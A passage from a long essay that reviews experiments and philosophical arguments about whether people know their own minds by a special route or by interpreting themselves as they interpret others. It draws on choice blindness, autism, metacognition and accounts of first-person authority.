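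Adults in these studies also misremembered what they used to think, much as the three-year-old did with the Smarties tube. In 1970 Bem and Keith McConnell asked students who had changed their reported attitude after writing an essay what they had thought a week earlier. According to Nisbett and Wilson, the students said they had held the new attitude all along, while a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. This is good evidence that people reconstruct their past attitudes from their present ones, but it doesn't show how they know their present ones.

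To find a mistaken report of a current state, researchers need another measure of that state. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 experiment that measured fear of snakes both by what people said and by how close they went to a snake. People who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds without taking them for a heartbeat, but they did not say that they were any less afraid.

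Nisbett and Wilson think that these people had become less afraid without noticing. If so, they misreported a current state, which is a problem for anyone who thinks we detect our own fear reliably. But the result does not fit self-interpretation well either. If people infer their own fear from evidence, the false heartbeat and their own boldness should have led them to say they were less afraid, but this evidence affected only what they did.

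### Defending a choice one never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then gave them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People reported the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials. On most of the others they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness, and they and others have since reported it with tastes, smells, sounds and political opinions.

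A participant who defends a face she didn't choose is mistaken about a choice she made seconds earlier and about her reasons for it. She may also be saying that she now prefers this face, and that could be true. She may have found the two faces almost equally attractive, and later experiments suggest that people come to prefer the option they were led to believe they chose.

A survey of moral opinions comes closer to testing current attitudes. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on the form. When the participants explained their answers, 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement. If they still held their original view, they were misreporting it. But some may never have had a settled opinion, or may have been convinced by the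 new arguments as they made them.

Recent experiments raise a different doubt, because people may notice the switch without mentioning it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports an experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong one eight times. They mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants correctly identified 84% of the switches and seldom picked out a trial without one. The ten people who had mentioned no switches during the experiment identified just as many as the others. Most of those ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for them anyway.

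People who have just learned about a trick may exaggerate how much they noticed, because of the same hindsight bias that affects children's answers about their past beliefs. They could also have remembered which photograph they chose and worked out the mismatch only afterwards. The experimenters could partly check this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after a switch than after an ordinary trial, even when the person didn't mention the switch. This suggests something in the brain registered the mismatch, but it doesn't show that the person was conscious of it.

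A second experiment showed 23 people black-and-white faces, as the original study had. The participants mentioned 60% of the switches at the time but identified only 43% afterwards, and they never mentioned 26%. So choice blindness may be real for faces that are hard to tell apart. The experiment with colour photographs is also a poor test of how people know their own preferences, because participants had to say which picture they thought had done better in a photography competition.

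People are more willing to mention a switch when they trust the experimenter less. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer crash halfway through the task, and an actor then fixed it either confidently or ineptly. On the next switch, 44% of those who met the inept experimenter pressed a button to say that they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who met the competent one. The effect faded by the following switch. In two further experiments, people who received hints before they started that the experimenter was incompetent were also more likely to report the first switch.

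They were also slightly more likely to report switches that hadn't happened, so the hints seem to have made them more willing to report a switch as well as better at noticing one. Even people who distrusted the experimenter failed to report most switches. Marchant and colleagues also mention a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and others in which 80% of people detected the switch after an interviewer helped them recall how they had chosen, compared with 33% without such an interview. People apparently have more information about their choices than they use when an experimenter hands them a photograph and asks why they chose it.

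### Whether there are two kinds of self-knowledge

Carruthers's main opponents accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, as these experiments show. In 2013 the philosopher Georges Rey defended what he called a modest introspectionism, the view that we have some special access to our attitudes even though we often confabulate. Carruthers answers that people cannot tell when they are using this supposed access and when they are confabulating. P.S. seemed as sure about the chicken shed as anyone is about their own reasons. Carruthers argues that if we had two ways of knowing our attitudes, we should expect some sign of which one we were using.

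In a 2009 reply to Carruthers, Brian Fiala and Shaun Nichols argued that the cases do not seem alike, because people who confabulate are typically not very confident, whereas someone who reports what she is thinking right now has no doubt. The evidence is mixed. Johansson and Hall's group found that people's explanations for switched choices were about as certain and detailed as their explanations for genuine ones. But both sets of explanations were about reasons, and people may have been confabulating in both.

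People's confidence in their self-reports is unlikely to show whether they know their own minds the way they know other people's. If they used a single faculty to interpret both, they would still be less sure when they had little evidence. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would feel most certain that something had influenced them when it was noticeable and plausible, whether or not it had.

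Even if Carruthers is right that we can't tell when we are interpreting ourselves and when we know our attitudes directly, both may still happen, because two different processes can produce results that feel the same. A man may be unable to tell whether he remembers his fifth birthday party or has pieced it together from photographs and his mother's stories, but that gives him no reason to think that nobody ever remembers a party.

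Carruthers is then left with an argument from simplicity. If self-interpretation explains the mistakes, it could also explain the correct reports, without a second mechanism. The argument has some force, but it would be stronger if the mistakes were spread evenly over everything people say about themselves. The clearest mistakes concern causes, past attitudes and an intention that the half of the brain controlling speech had no access to. A mechanism that detects current attitudes would have nothing to detect in these cases. Choice blindness fits this pattern too, since people are more likely to report a switch when they were confident of their original choice.

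This gives Carruthers's opponents a partial answer to his demand that they say when we interpret ourselves and when we don't. They can predict that misleading cues will have little effect on reports of firm current attitudes. The ISA theory implies that these reports should also go wrong if the cues are misleading enough. An experimenter could test the two predictions by giving students a misleading cue about their attitude to higher fees, then asking what they think and offering them a petition against the increase. If the cue changed what they said but not whether they signed, that would be much better evidence for Carruthers than any of these experiments.

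## Whether reading oneself and reading others break down together

Psychologists have also tested the rival theories by studying people who have trouble understanding others or themselves. If Carruthers is right that a single faculty reads both our own minds and other people's, a fault in it should impair both abilities, whereas two separate faculties could fail independently.

Whether the two abilities fail together or one fails alone, the result would not be conclusive. A condition might damage two separate faculties at once, and one ability could seem to fail alone just because its test was harder. The best evidence for two faculties would be one person who understands only other people and another who understands only herself, since a difference in difficulty couldn't explain both cases.

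In healthy people, psychologists can instead test whether there is a shared faculty by trying to keep it busy. Reading an email while following a phone call is hard because both use the same capacity for language. If people use one faculty to interpret both themselves and others, working out what a stranger feels should make it harder for them to judge their own state of mind at that moment.

### The box of plasters

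Many autistic people have difficulty working out what others believe or feel. If we use the same faculty to understand our own minds and other people's, they should also have difficulty working out their own mental states. Goldman, as well as Nichols and Stich, predicted that they would not.

Autistic children tend to do equally badly on the two questions of the Smarties task. But when experimenters instead asked what the child had *said* was in the tube, and what another person would say, autistic children did better on the question about themselves. They may have remembered what they had said without connecting it to a belief.

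Williams and Happé (2009), in *‘What did I say?’ versus ‘What did I think?’*, therefore devised a task in which the child never says what they expect to find in the container. The experimenter pretended to have cut his finger and asked the child to pass him a plaster. The child picked the plasters box from three containers and found birthday candles in it. The experimenter then asked what the child had thought was inside, and what the child's teacher would think was inside.

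Of 52 autistic children, 52% answered correctly about their own belief and 69% about the teacher's. Among 25 children with learning disabilities, of similar age and verbal ability, the figures were 92% and 88%. The table shows how many children got only one of the two questions right.

| Group | Right only about the teacher | Right only about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 52 autistic children | 11 | 2 |
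| 25 children with learning disabilities | 1 | 2 |
| 41 typically developing children | 7 | 2 |

The imbalance was statistically significant only for the autistic children. But the younger, typically developing children showed a similar imbalance, and there were fewer of them. Nearly all the children with learning disabilities got both questions right, which left little room for a difference to appear.

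Williams and Happé had also predicted that only autistic children would find the self question harder with the plasters than with the Smarties. But the difference was significant only for the typically developing children. Nine of them passed the self question only with the Smarties, and one only with the plasters. Among the 19 autistic children who did both tasks, the numbers were four and one. Saying "Smarties" aloud probably helps many children, autistic or not, to remember what they thought. The autistic children's difficulty with the plasters may therefore have as much to do with memory as with self-knowledge.

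### Knee jerks and mistaken drawings

Autistic children also make mistakes about what they intended. In *Representing intentions in self and other*, Williams and Happé (2010) tapped children below the knee with a reflex hammer until a leg jerked, then asked, "Did you mean to move your leg?" Of 22 autistic children, 15 correctly said no, compared with 21 of 22 children of similar age and ability. In a slightly larger autistic group, children who did better on false-belief tasks also did better on this question, after allowing for age and verbal ability.

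In a second experiment, the child saw a drawing of a boy with a missing ear on a transparent sheet and drew in the ear. A second sheet lay on top, with a drawing of a cup that lacked a handle, so the child had actually drawn the cup's handle. The experimenter separated the sheets and asked what the child had meant to draw and what the child had thought he or she was drawing. The child then watched a film of an adult being tricked in the same way and answered the same questions about the adult.

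The 34 autistic children did worse than 30 comparison children on both questions about the adult. They also did worse at saying what they themselves had meant to draw, but not significantly worse at saying what they had thought they were drawing. An earlier version of the experiment, by James Russell and Elisabeth Hill, found little sign that autistic children had difficulty. Williams and Happé point out that some of its pictures were too alike for a mistake to be obvious. In one pair, the child meant to draw smoke coming from a house and ended up drawing smoke coming from a boat.

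These results fit the idea of a shared faculty, since the same children had trouble with their own intentions and with someone else's. But in both experiments, as in the Smarties task, the children answered questions about a state that was already over. Nichols and Stich could say that the children had detected their intentions at the time and later reasoned badly about them.

### Why some psychologists infer an inner channel

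Williams, Lind and Happé (2009), in *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*, agree with Carruthers that the evidence from autism counts against two independent mechanisms for reading oneself and reading others, and against the view that self-knowledge comes first. But they think it favors a single faculty with two modes of access, one for other people and one for oneself, over Carruthers's own theory.

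The inference depends on autistic people finding their own minds harder to understand than other people's. Damage to a shared faculty would explain why they have trouble understanding both, but not why they have more trouble understanding their own. An additional fault in an inner channel could explain the difference.

Carruthers can explain the same pattern without an inner channel. Williams and Happé suggest that autistic children may solve these tasks by learning rules about how people behave, and point out that a child has far more opportunity to watch others than herself. A child who relied on such rules would do better on tasks about other people than on tasks about herself, even if she had never had an inner channel. The pattern is also uncertain, since the evidence for it comes largely from the task with the plasters.

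### Knowing how sure to be

Most research on autistic people's metacognition measures how well they judge their own performance. For example, psychologists may have participants answer questions and say how confident they are in each answer, then check whether the confident answers were right more often.

Carpenter and Williams (2022), in *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism*, combined 17 studies of 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. On average, the autistic participants' metacognitive judgments were less accurate by 0.47 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.75). The gap varied with the kind of judgment. In this table, a negative number means that the autistic participants were less accurate.

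| What the person judges | Comparisons | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer she has given is right | 12 | −0.45 | −0.71 to −0.20 |
| Whether she will remember something she has studied | 4 | 0.01 | −0.84 to 0.85 |
| Whether she would recognise an answer she can't recall | 2 | −0.80 | −1.09 to −0.50 |
| How many questions she gets right overall | 2 | −1.10 | −1.57 to −0.62 |

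Carpenter and Williams conclude that autistic people judge their own learning normally. *Judgment of Learning Accuracy in High-functioning Adolescents and Adults* (Grainger, Williams and Lind, 2016) found typical accuracy in both age groups. But the near-zero average difference also includes two experiments by another team, with differences of −1.06 and +0.96, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a large difference in either direction. The last row is uncertain too, because one of its two studies compared groups that differed in age, IQ and test scores.

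The gap was also larger among children (0.59) than among adults (0.27), and the adult figure could easily be due to chance. If autistic adults still have trouble understanding other people, this is a problem for the view that we use one faculty to interpret both ourselves and others. Carpenter and Williams suggest that autistic adults may have learned to compensate, reaching the same accuracy in a different way.

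A betting experiment offers some support for this idea. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, had people decide which of two images contained more dots and then bet up to five counters on their answer. Autistic adults bet as accurately as other adults but took longer to place their bets. They may have been using a more laborious method to work out how sure to be, or they may have been more cautious.

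*Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* (2025) describes the question as unresolved and notes that results depend on the task, its difficulty and how researchers score it. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* (2025) compared employees' scores on a reasoning test with their own estimates of those scores. Among low scorers, autistic employees overestimated themselves less than their colleagues did, and among high scorers they underestimated themselves more. Autistic employees seem to have rated themselves lower whatever their score, which made the low scorers more accurate than their colleagues and the high scorers less accurate.

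### The same judgment with and without words

Carruthers joined several of these psychologists to test his theory directly. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) report three experiments in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*. The first compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 others of similar IQ. Their average age was about 13.

In each of 60 trials, the participant saw two patches and had three seconds to choose the lighter or the more densely dotted one. In one task, the participant then chose between a triangle and a circle. The triangle added 30 points if the answer was right and subtracted 30 if it was wrong, while the circle added or subtracted 10. The triangle was therefore the better choice only when the answer was probably right. In the other task, the question "Are you confident?" replaced the shapes, and "yes" scored the same as the triangle and "no" the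 same as the circle.

Nicholson and colleagues scored both tasks with two measures from signal detection theory. The first, d′, shows how well someone tells the patches apart, with 0 meaning that she is guessing. The second, meta-d′, is in the same units and shows how well her confidence or her gambles separate her right answers from her wrong ones. They then divided one by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

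An M-ratio of 1 means her confidence reflects all the information she used to choose a patch, and a ratio of 0 means her confidence is unrelated to whether she was right.

On the question about confidence, the autistic participants had an average M-ratio of 0.51 and the others 1.45, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. On the gambling task, the autistic participants averaged 1.04 and the others 0.60, but the difference was not significant. The article reports this difference as 0.45 standard deviations, but the averages and the test result both imply about 0.21. *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019) had found the same contrast in autistic adults, with a task that let participants skip difficult trials.

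The contrast matters because someone who reports exactly how sure she feels will still score badly if she often feels sure when she is wrong. The gambling results make this a less likely explanation of the autistic participants' scores. When gambling, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as other people did, so they evidently had the information but used it less well when asked whether they were confident. They could have had trouble with the wording of the question, but the two groups had similar verbal IQs.

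Nichols and Stich could still accept the result. Deciding whether to call oneself confident may take reasoning about how hard the choice was, and on their account that reasoning depends on theory of mind. Their monitoring mechanism would only let a participant know that she believed the left patch was lighter.

### Reading a voice while judging oneself

In the second experiment, Nicholson and colleagues assigned 160 healthy students to four groups of 40. One group did the gambling task alone, and another did the confidence task alone. The other two groups did the same tasks while also doing a mindreading task. They listened through headphones to actors speaking short phrases, such as "That's not what I was told". After each phrase they heard two words, such as "uneasy" and "provoked", and had to repeat the one that described the speaker's state of mind. They won 30 pence for every right answer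 and lost 30 for every wrong or missing one.

The extra task had little effect on gambling. The average M-ratio was 1.33 without it and 1.08 with it, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. On the confidence task, the average M-ratio fell from 1.52 to 0.02, or 0.47 standard deviations. Nicholson and colleagues give a p-value of .01 for this fall, though the averages and standard deviations in their table imply about .04. The students told the patches apart just as well as before.

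A second task might disturb people's confidence judgments just by giving them more to do. The gambling groups partly control for this, since they did almost the same task and their performance did not get worse. But a question in words may need more attention than a choice between two shapes, so in the third experiment Nicholson and colleagues tested whether a second task that did not involve mindreading would also lower the M-ratio.

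One new group of 31 people heard the same recordings during the confidence task but only had to say whether the speaker was male or female. Because people might notice the speaker's feelings anyway, another 31 heard different actors read the sentences in a neutral voice with the words in reverse order (for example, "home at helps never he"). Neither group had a significantly lower M-ratio than the students who had done the confidence task alone, and both had a higher M-ratio than the students who had judged the speaker's state of mind. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that mindreading in particular interferes with judging one's own confidence.

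Their other figures make that conclusion less secure. The table shows all four groups who did the confidence task.

| Second task | d′ | meta-d′ | Average M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Speaker's state of mind | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Speaker's sex, same recordings | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Speaker's sex, reversed sentences | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

The students who judged the speaker's state of mind had an average M-ratio of almost zero, but their average meta-d′ was 1.13. A ratio becomes extreme when its denominator is very small, so a few students who could hardly tell the patches apart may have pulled the average down a long way. Dividing by d′ is useful when groups differ in how well they see the patches, but these groups hardly differed.

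On meta-d′ alone, people who judged the speaker's sex from the original recordings did as badly as those who judged the speaker's state of mind. The group that heard reversed sentences scored in between and did not differ reliably from either the students with no second task or those who did the mindreading task. The original recordings may have set off mindreading whether or not people wanted it, as Nicholson and colleagues could argue, but the same scores would also result if any demanding task made people's confidence less accurate.

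The researchers acknowledge that choosing between new emotion words each time may simply be harder than repeatedly saying "male" or "female". A better control would be an equally hard listening task unrelated to minds, such as identifying the instrument playing a short tune. The people in the third experiment were also a separate group, about four years older than the students they were compared with.

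If people use the same faculty to read themselves and others, judging their own confidence should make it harder to read other people, as well as the reverse. But the students identified the speaker's state of mind almost as often during the confidence task (77% of the time) as during the gambling task (79%). They may have concentrated on the voices at the expense of their confidence judgments. An experimenter could test this by changing how much each task paid.

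Even if the interference is real, theories other than Carruthers's could also explain it. Nicholson and colleagues accept that it would also fit the view that people understand others by first knowing themselves. It fits the idea of a single faculty with an inner channel equally well, since that faculty would be just as busy.

Individual differences provide weaker evidence of the same kind. In the first two experiments, people with better confidence judgments were slightly better at describing short films in which two triangles seem to trick or persuade each other, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.26. But they were no better or worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Nicholson and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 90 people to reliably detect correlations this small, and these two had 50 and 40.

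### Monkeys that decline to answer

The gambling task comes from research on animals. In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace trained monkeys to make a choice, such as picking the longest of several lines, and then to bet on whether they had been right. The monkeys tended to bet high after right choices and low after wrong ones. In other experiments, macaques could skip trials, and mostly skipped difficult ones.

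Some psychologists conclude that macaques know when they are uncertain. Since there is no evidence that macaques understand what other macaques believe, this would mean that an animal can have metacognition without mindreading, which contradicts Carruthers's theory.

Carruthers replies that a monkey can be uncertain without knowing that it is. If a choice comes easily, the monkey feels good and the large bet looks attractive. If the choice is difficult, the monkey feels uneasy and the small bet looks better. It only has to pick the option that seems best at the time, which doesn't require thinking about its own mind.

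The gambling results partly support him. Autistic participants and students busy with another mindreading task gambled as well as anyone else, so people can apparently gamble well without much help from whatever they use to report their confidence. But monkeys might do it differently. Nicholson and colleagues also mention that there may be several kinds of metacognition, with one guiding gambles and another verbal reports. The experiments can't rule this out, and if it is right, macaques may have a simple form of self-knowledge after all.

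### Movements that seem to belong to someone else

Nichols and Stich looked to schizophrenia for people who can understand others but not themselves. Some people with schizophrenia have passivity symptoms, such as feeling that somebody else is moving their arm or putting thoughts into their head. These patients may still do well on tests of understanding other people. Nichols and Stich take this as a sign that the monitoring mechanism can fail while the theory of mind still works.

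Carruthers replies that the failure is in the brain's monitoring of action. When you reach for a cup, your brain uses its own command to the muscles to predict how the movement will feel. A touch you have predicted feels weaker, which is probably why you can't tickle yourself. If the prediction goes wrong, your own movement can feel as if it came from outside.

On this explanation, a man who says that someone else raised his arm may know what he wanted to do but be mistaken about what caused the movement. His mindreading faculty receives the sight and feel of a rising arm without the usual signs that he raised it, so he concludes that someone else did. Carruthers can extend the explanation to inserted thoughts because he regards inner speech as a kind of rehearsed action. A silent sentence could then seem to come from someone else for the same reason the arm movement does.

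This explanation is plausible, so passivity symptoms alone don't show that anyone has lost access to their intentions. Nichols and Stich would have a stronger case if they found patients who could not say what they were about to do before they started moving, but could still say what other people were about to do. Such patients may be hard to find, since many people with schizophrenia also have trouble understanding others, and some do not recognise that they are ill.

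Carruthers goes further, holding that no clinical or developmental evidence separates the two abilities. In *Guilt by dissociation*, Robbins (2009) calls this conclusion "premature at best". Robbins has a point because, as Roche argued, ordinary tests might miss a loss of direct access.

### Brain regions that respond to both

When people think about what others believe, several parts of the brain become more active, including the temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Some of these regions also become more active when people think about themselves, as they did when Saxe's participants recalled their own past beliefs. We would expect this overlap if people used a single faculty to interpret both themselves and others.

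But a region that responds in both cases may be doing something different in each. Brain scanners measure changes in blood flow across large numbers of neurons, so one active region could contain two intermingled groups, one for oneself and one for other people. Or the region might store the concept of belief, which two separate mechanisms could use. Different patterns of activity wouldn't prove there are two faculties either. Carruthers expects some differences even with a single faculty, since people have extra evidence about themselves.

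Studies of brain damage are more informative because they show what a person can still do without a particular region. Carpenter and Williams describe a 2004 study of people with damage to the right side of the medial prefrontal cortex. These patients could judge accurately whether their answers were right, but not whether they would recognise an answer they had failed to recall. In another study, people with Alzheimer's disease had trouble with both judgments but could still judge how well they had learned something. Metacognition therefore seems to include several abilities that can fail separately. Even if one of them relies on the same faculty as mindreading, the others may not. Neither study included the simpler question of what people believed.

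## What remains of introspective privilege

The evidence from autism, dual-task experiments and brain damage leaves open whether we use the same faculty to interpret our own minds and other people's. Even if Carruthers is right that we do, we might still know our own minds better than anyone else knows them, because the traditional belief that self-knowledge is special combines several claims, and a shared faculty would threaten only some of them.

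### The parts of the claim

The traditional view holds, in part, that people have a way of knowing their own mental states that nobody else has. Byrne's *Introspection and Evidence* gives the example of an itch. Other people can learn that you have one by watching you scratch, noticing a recent insect bite or asking you, but you need none of these. People may also be right about their own states more often than others are. Descartes added that they cannot be wrong. In daily life, we also grant people some authority about their own minds. If a guest says that she wants to go home, her host doesn't normally reply that she is mistaken.

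Philosophers use "privileged access" for different parts of this claim. It often means a private route or private information. In Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), Byrne calls the private route "peculiar" access and uses "privileged" to mean that our beliefs about our own states are more likely to be knowledge than our beliefs about other people's. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) uses "privileged" as Byrne does, but also compares self-knowledge with knowledge of everyday objects, which is a harder test. A woman could know what she wants better than her sister does, but less well than she knows there is a chair in front of her.

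Byrne argues that having a private way of knowing our own minds is independent of being more accurate about them. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he compares self-knowledge with sight. We can see that something is red without knowing anything about its history, but we may still be wrong about what we see.

Hardly anyone now defends complete immunity to error about our own minds, but many philosophers accept a narrower immunity to error about whose mental state it is. You might hear someone say she's hungry and wrongly think it's your friend. But when you feel hungry, you don't seem able to be wrong about whose hunger it is. A philosopher commenting on Carruthers's essay uses this difference to argue against the idea that we know our own minds and other people's through a single faculty. But a single faculty could produce the same difference, because it receives only your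 own feelings and inner speech and so doesn't have to work out whose they are. Patients who think someone has put thoughts into their heads may be an exception even to this narrow immunity.

The dispute about authority is partly about what the word means. Another commentator, Jordi Fernández, counts people as authoritative if they are more reliable about their own thoughts than about other people's. Carruthers, the best-known critic of introspective access to beliefs and decisions, replies that nobody would call a person an authority for being right about herself 25% of the time and about others 20% of the time, or even 80% and 75%. He thinks authority means that other people can't normally overrule us about our own thoughts, and he denies that we have it. But he doesn't deny that we have an accuracy advantage, and he calls the question of who is right more often "entirely open". Rimkevičius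 (2019), in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, finds the same position in Carruthers's book.

People may not grant each other as much authority over their own minds as philosophers suppose. Dominic Murphy, who largely agrees with Carruthers, points out that we often ask "Is that what you really want?" Carruthers answers that when we ask this, we doubt only the other person's sincerity. That seems wrong for small children at least, since a father who tells his three-year-old "You're not hungry, you're tired" isn't accusing her of lying.

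### From one mechanism to no advantage

Even if people interpret themselves and others with one faculty, they need not be equally good at both, because accuracy also depends on the evidence. People interpreting themselves can draw on inner speech, imagery, feelings and a lifetime of observation that nobody else has.

Having more cues could make a person more accurate about herself than an observer is, even if her cues are no more reliable. Suppose she wants to know whether she has decided to leave her job, each cue points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the cues go wrong independently. An observer with one cue will be right 70% of the time. If the person herself has three cues and goes with the majority, she will be right whenever at least two of them are, which happens with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%.

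| Cues available | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| One cue that is right 70% of the time | 70% |
| Three such cues | 78% |
| Five such cues | 84% |
| One such cue and two that are right 40% of the time | 50% |

The last row shows how extra evidence can make a judgment less accurate. If she wishes she were brave enough to resign, her daydreams about it may mislead her more often than not, and an observer who doesn't know about them will then judge more accurately. Whether private evidence helps therefore depends on what she is judging and what she would like to be true.

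Georges Rey thinks the private evidence that Carruthers allows is too thin to explain how reliably people know their own minds. He imagines lying awake with an itch in his ear, an advertising jingle in his head, images of Paris, and a sudden memory of a minor encounter with a neighbour. He could be confident that he was looking forward to Paris and resented the neighbour, but he doubts that anyone could infer this from these experiences. He proposes that the mind tags some of its representations, much as a filename extension shows which program produced the file. On his view, we confabulate when we fail to attend to the tags.

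Carruthers replies that we can hear a friend on the telephone hoping, doubting or fearing something, though we have only her words and voice to go on. The comparison is imperfect, because the friend is trying to make herself understood, whereas a stray image of Paris isn't meant to communicate anything. But Rey's argument also needs people to be reliable about their own thoughts when they are lying awake, and he says he knows of no studies that measure this. He relies on the fact that people usually remember such thoughts and act in keeping with them.

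A way of knowing that only one person has can also be unreliable. Some people with diabetes are sure they can feel their blood sugar falling, but meter readings often show that they are wrong. Anyone with a meter can judge their blood sugar more accurately than they can by feel, even though nobody else has access to those feelings.

### Who is right more often

Psychologists have compared self-knowledge with other people's judgments mostly by studying personality. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Simine Vazire (2010) predicted that people would be the best judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside. She expected others to be better judges of traits that people badly want to have, because self-esteem would distort self-ratings.

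She had 165 people rate their own personalities. Four friends and up to four strangers also rated each person. To find out who was right, she then gave the participants behavioural tests that measured each trait independently of the ratings.

| Traits related to | Easy to see from outside? | Strongly desirable? | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, such as anxiety | No | Less so | The person herself |
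| Intellect, such as intelligence | Less so | Yes | Her friends |
| Extraversion, such as talkativeness | Yes | Less so | No clear difference, even with strangers |

These results fit the idea that people have extra evidence about themselves but don't always use it well. An anxious woman, for example, has often felt her heart race when her friends noticed nothing. Carruthers agrees that she can introspect such feelings, and the results don't require any introspection of beliefs or decisions.

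Other studies find no general advantage for the self. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Matthias Mehl had people wear a recorder that sampled the sounds of their daily lives over four days. People close to the participants predicted the participants' behavior as accurately as the participants themselves did. Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones's *An Other Perspective on Personality* (2010), a meta-analysis of ratings of more than 44,000 people, found that other people's ratings predicted academic and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

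Traits are an imperfect stand-in for current beliefs, however. A trait is a pattern over months or years, so even someone who could detect all her own thoughts would have to remember and summarise them to say whether she is an anxious person. Rimkevičius similarly says that knowledge of one's personality depends on knowledge of simpler mental states. Most personality ratings also involve comparison with other people, so a man may know exactly how often he worries and still misjudge whether that is a lot. In Nichols and Stich's terms, he has detected his states correctly but reasoned badly about them.

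Jessie Sun and Vazire (2019), in *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, asked 248 people four times a day for a week how they had just been behaving and feeling. Observers rated the participants after listening to recordings from the same periods. People's reports tracked the observers' ratings of how outgoing and conscientious they were being, and probably of how anxious or upset they were. The agreement was weaker for how kind or considerate they were being. But because the study used the observers' ratings as the standard, it could not have shown that participants knew better than the observers.

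Research on how well people read each other's thoughts has the opposite problem. William Ickes and his colleagues film two people talking, then have each person watch the film and write down what they were thinking at particular moments. Other people watch the film and guess those thoughts. The experimenters treat the person's own account as correct, so no observer can be more accurate than that person.

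To compare people's descriptions of themselves fairly with observers' descriptions of them, researchers need a measure of the mental state that favours neither. Morris and colleagues came closest, using people's choices of homes, and found that people described themselves more accurately than observers did. This is good evidence of an accuracy advantage, at least for things people paid attention to while choosing. None of these studies makes the same comparison for a passing judgment or a current belief.

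### Authority without detection

Some philosophers think that the authority of self-reports doesn't come from detecting anything. If they are right, experiments on how accurate self-reports are may miss what is special about speaking for oneself.

#### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that we know our own beliefs primarily by making up our minds. A juror asked whether she believes the defendant is guilty weighs the evidence and reaches a verdict, rather than searching herself for a belief. Reaching the verdict settles what she believes, and no observer can settle it for her. A handout on the book from MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) quotes Moran's view that "a person does not just happen to have this remarkable capacity". He thinks it is part of being a person.

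Byrne objects in Byrne and Boyle that our minds are often already made up. To say whether you believe that Obama was born in Hawaii, you just recall that he was, without weighing evidence. Matthew Boyle had defended Moran by arguing that anyone who can understand speech and the word "believe" must be able to know her beliefs by making up her mind. Even if Boyle is right, it doesn't follow that we usually know our beliefs that way.

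Moran's account doesn't directly cover a three-year-old who says she thought there were pencils in the Smarties tube. She can't settle what she believed a minute ago by making up her mind now. As with ascent routines, her mistake may come from using a method that works only for present beliefs.

#### Expressing the state

Dorit Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), compares what people say about their current mental states with smiles and groans. When a child hugs her aunt, nobody asks the child for evidence that she is happy. If she says "I'm so happy you're here", the words express her happiness as directly as the hug does, but they also state something that can be true or false. Bar-On thinks we don't ask the child for reasons because the child is expressing the state she names.

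When the three-year-old first sees the tube and says "Smarties!", she expresses her belief that it contains Smarties. By the time she says "I thought there were pencils", she no longer has that belief, so she can't express it. Bar-On can therefore treat her statement as an ordinary report about the past, with no special authority.

This explains why we usually take people's word about their present states, but it doesn't show how often they are right. Someone at the dentist may mistakenly cry "That hurts!" a moment before the drill touches her tooth. If people often made such mistakes about their beliefs, we would have good reason to question them despite the form of their words.

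#### Living up to one's word

Victoria McGeer argued in 1996 that people help make their self-descriptions true by living up to them. A man who tells his friends that he wants to give up smoking gives them reason to expect him to act accordingly. If they then see him buying cigarettes, they will want an explanation, and he will have to change what he does or take back what he said. Because only he can keep his word, what he says about himself has a special standing, even if he knew his own desires no better than his friends did when he spoke.

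This is plausible for intentions and long-term wants, but it covers less of the mind than it seems to. In his exchange with Carruthers, Rey notes that many self-descriptions don't commit us to anything. A woman who says she is wondering about the weather has nothing to live up to, and one who admits to a fear or a forbidden desire may hope to get rid of it.

McGeer too can treat the Smarties error as outside the scope of first-person authority, because nobody can live up to a belief she has already given up. But McGeer's account fits the child who told Atance and O'Neill that she had fetched a cup to put sand in it. Her explanation made her earlier action match the belief she had just claimed. If McGeer is right, children should gain authority gradually, as adults hold them to their word and they learn which of their statements they can stand by.

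All three accounts can easily accommodate the children's errors but gain little support from them, because the accounts limit authority to a person's present states of mind. Carruthers could accept much of what these philosophers say about why we take people's word, since none of it requires a special mechanism for detecting beliefs.

### Whether a rational person could be blind to her own beliefs

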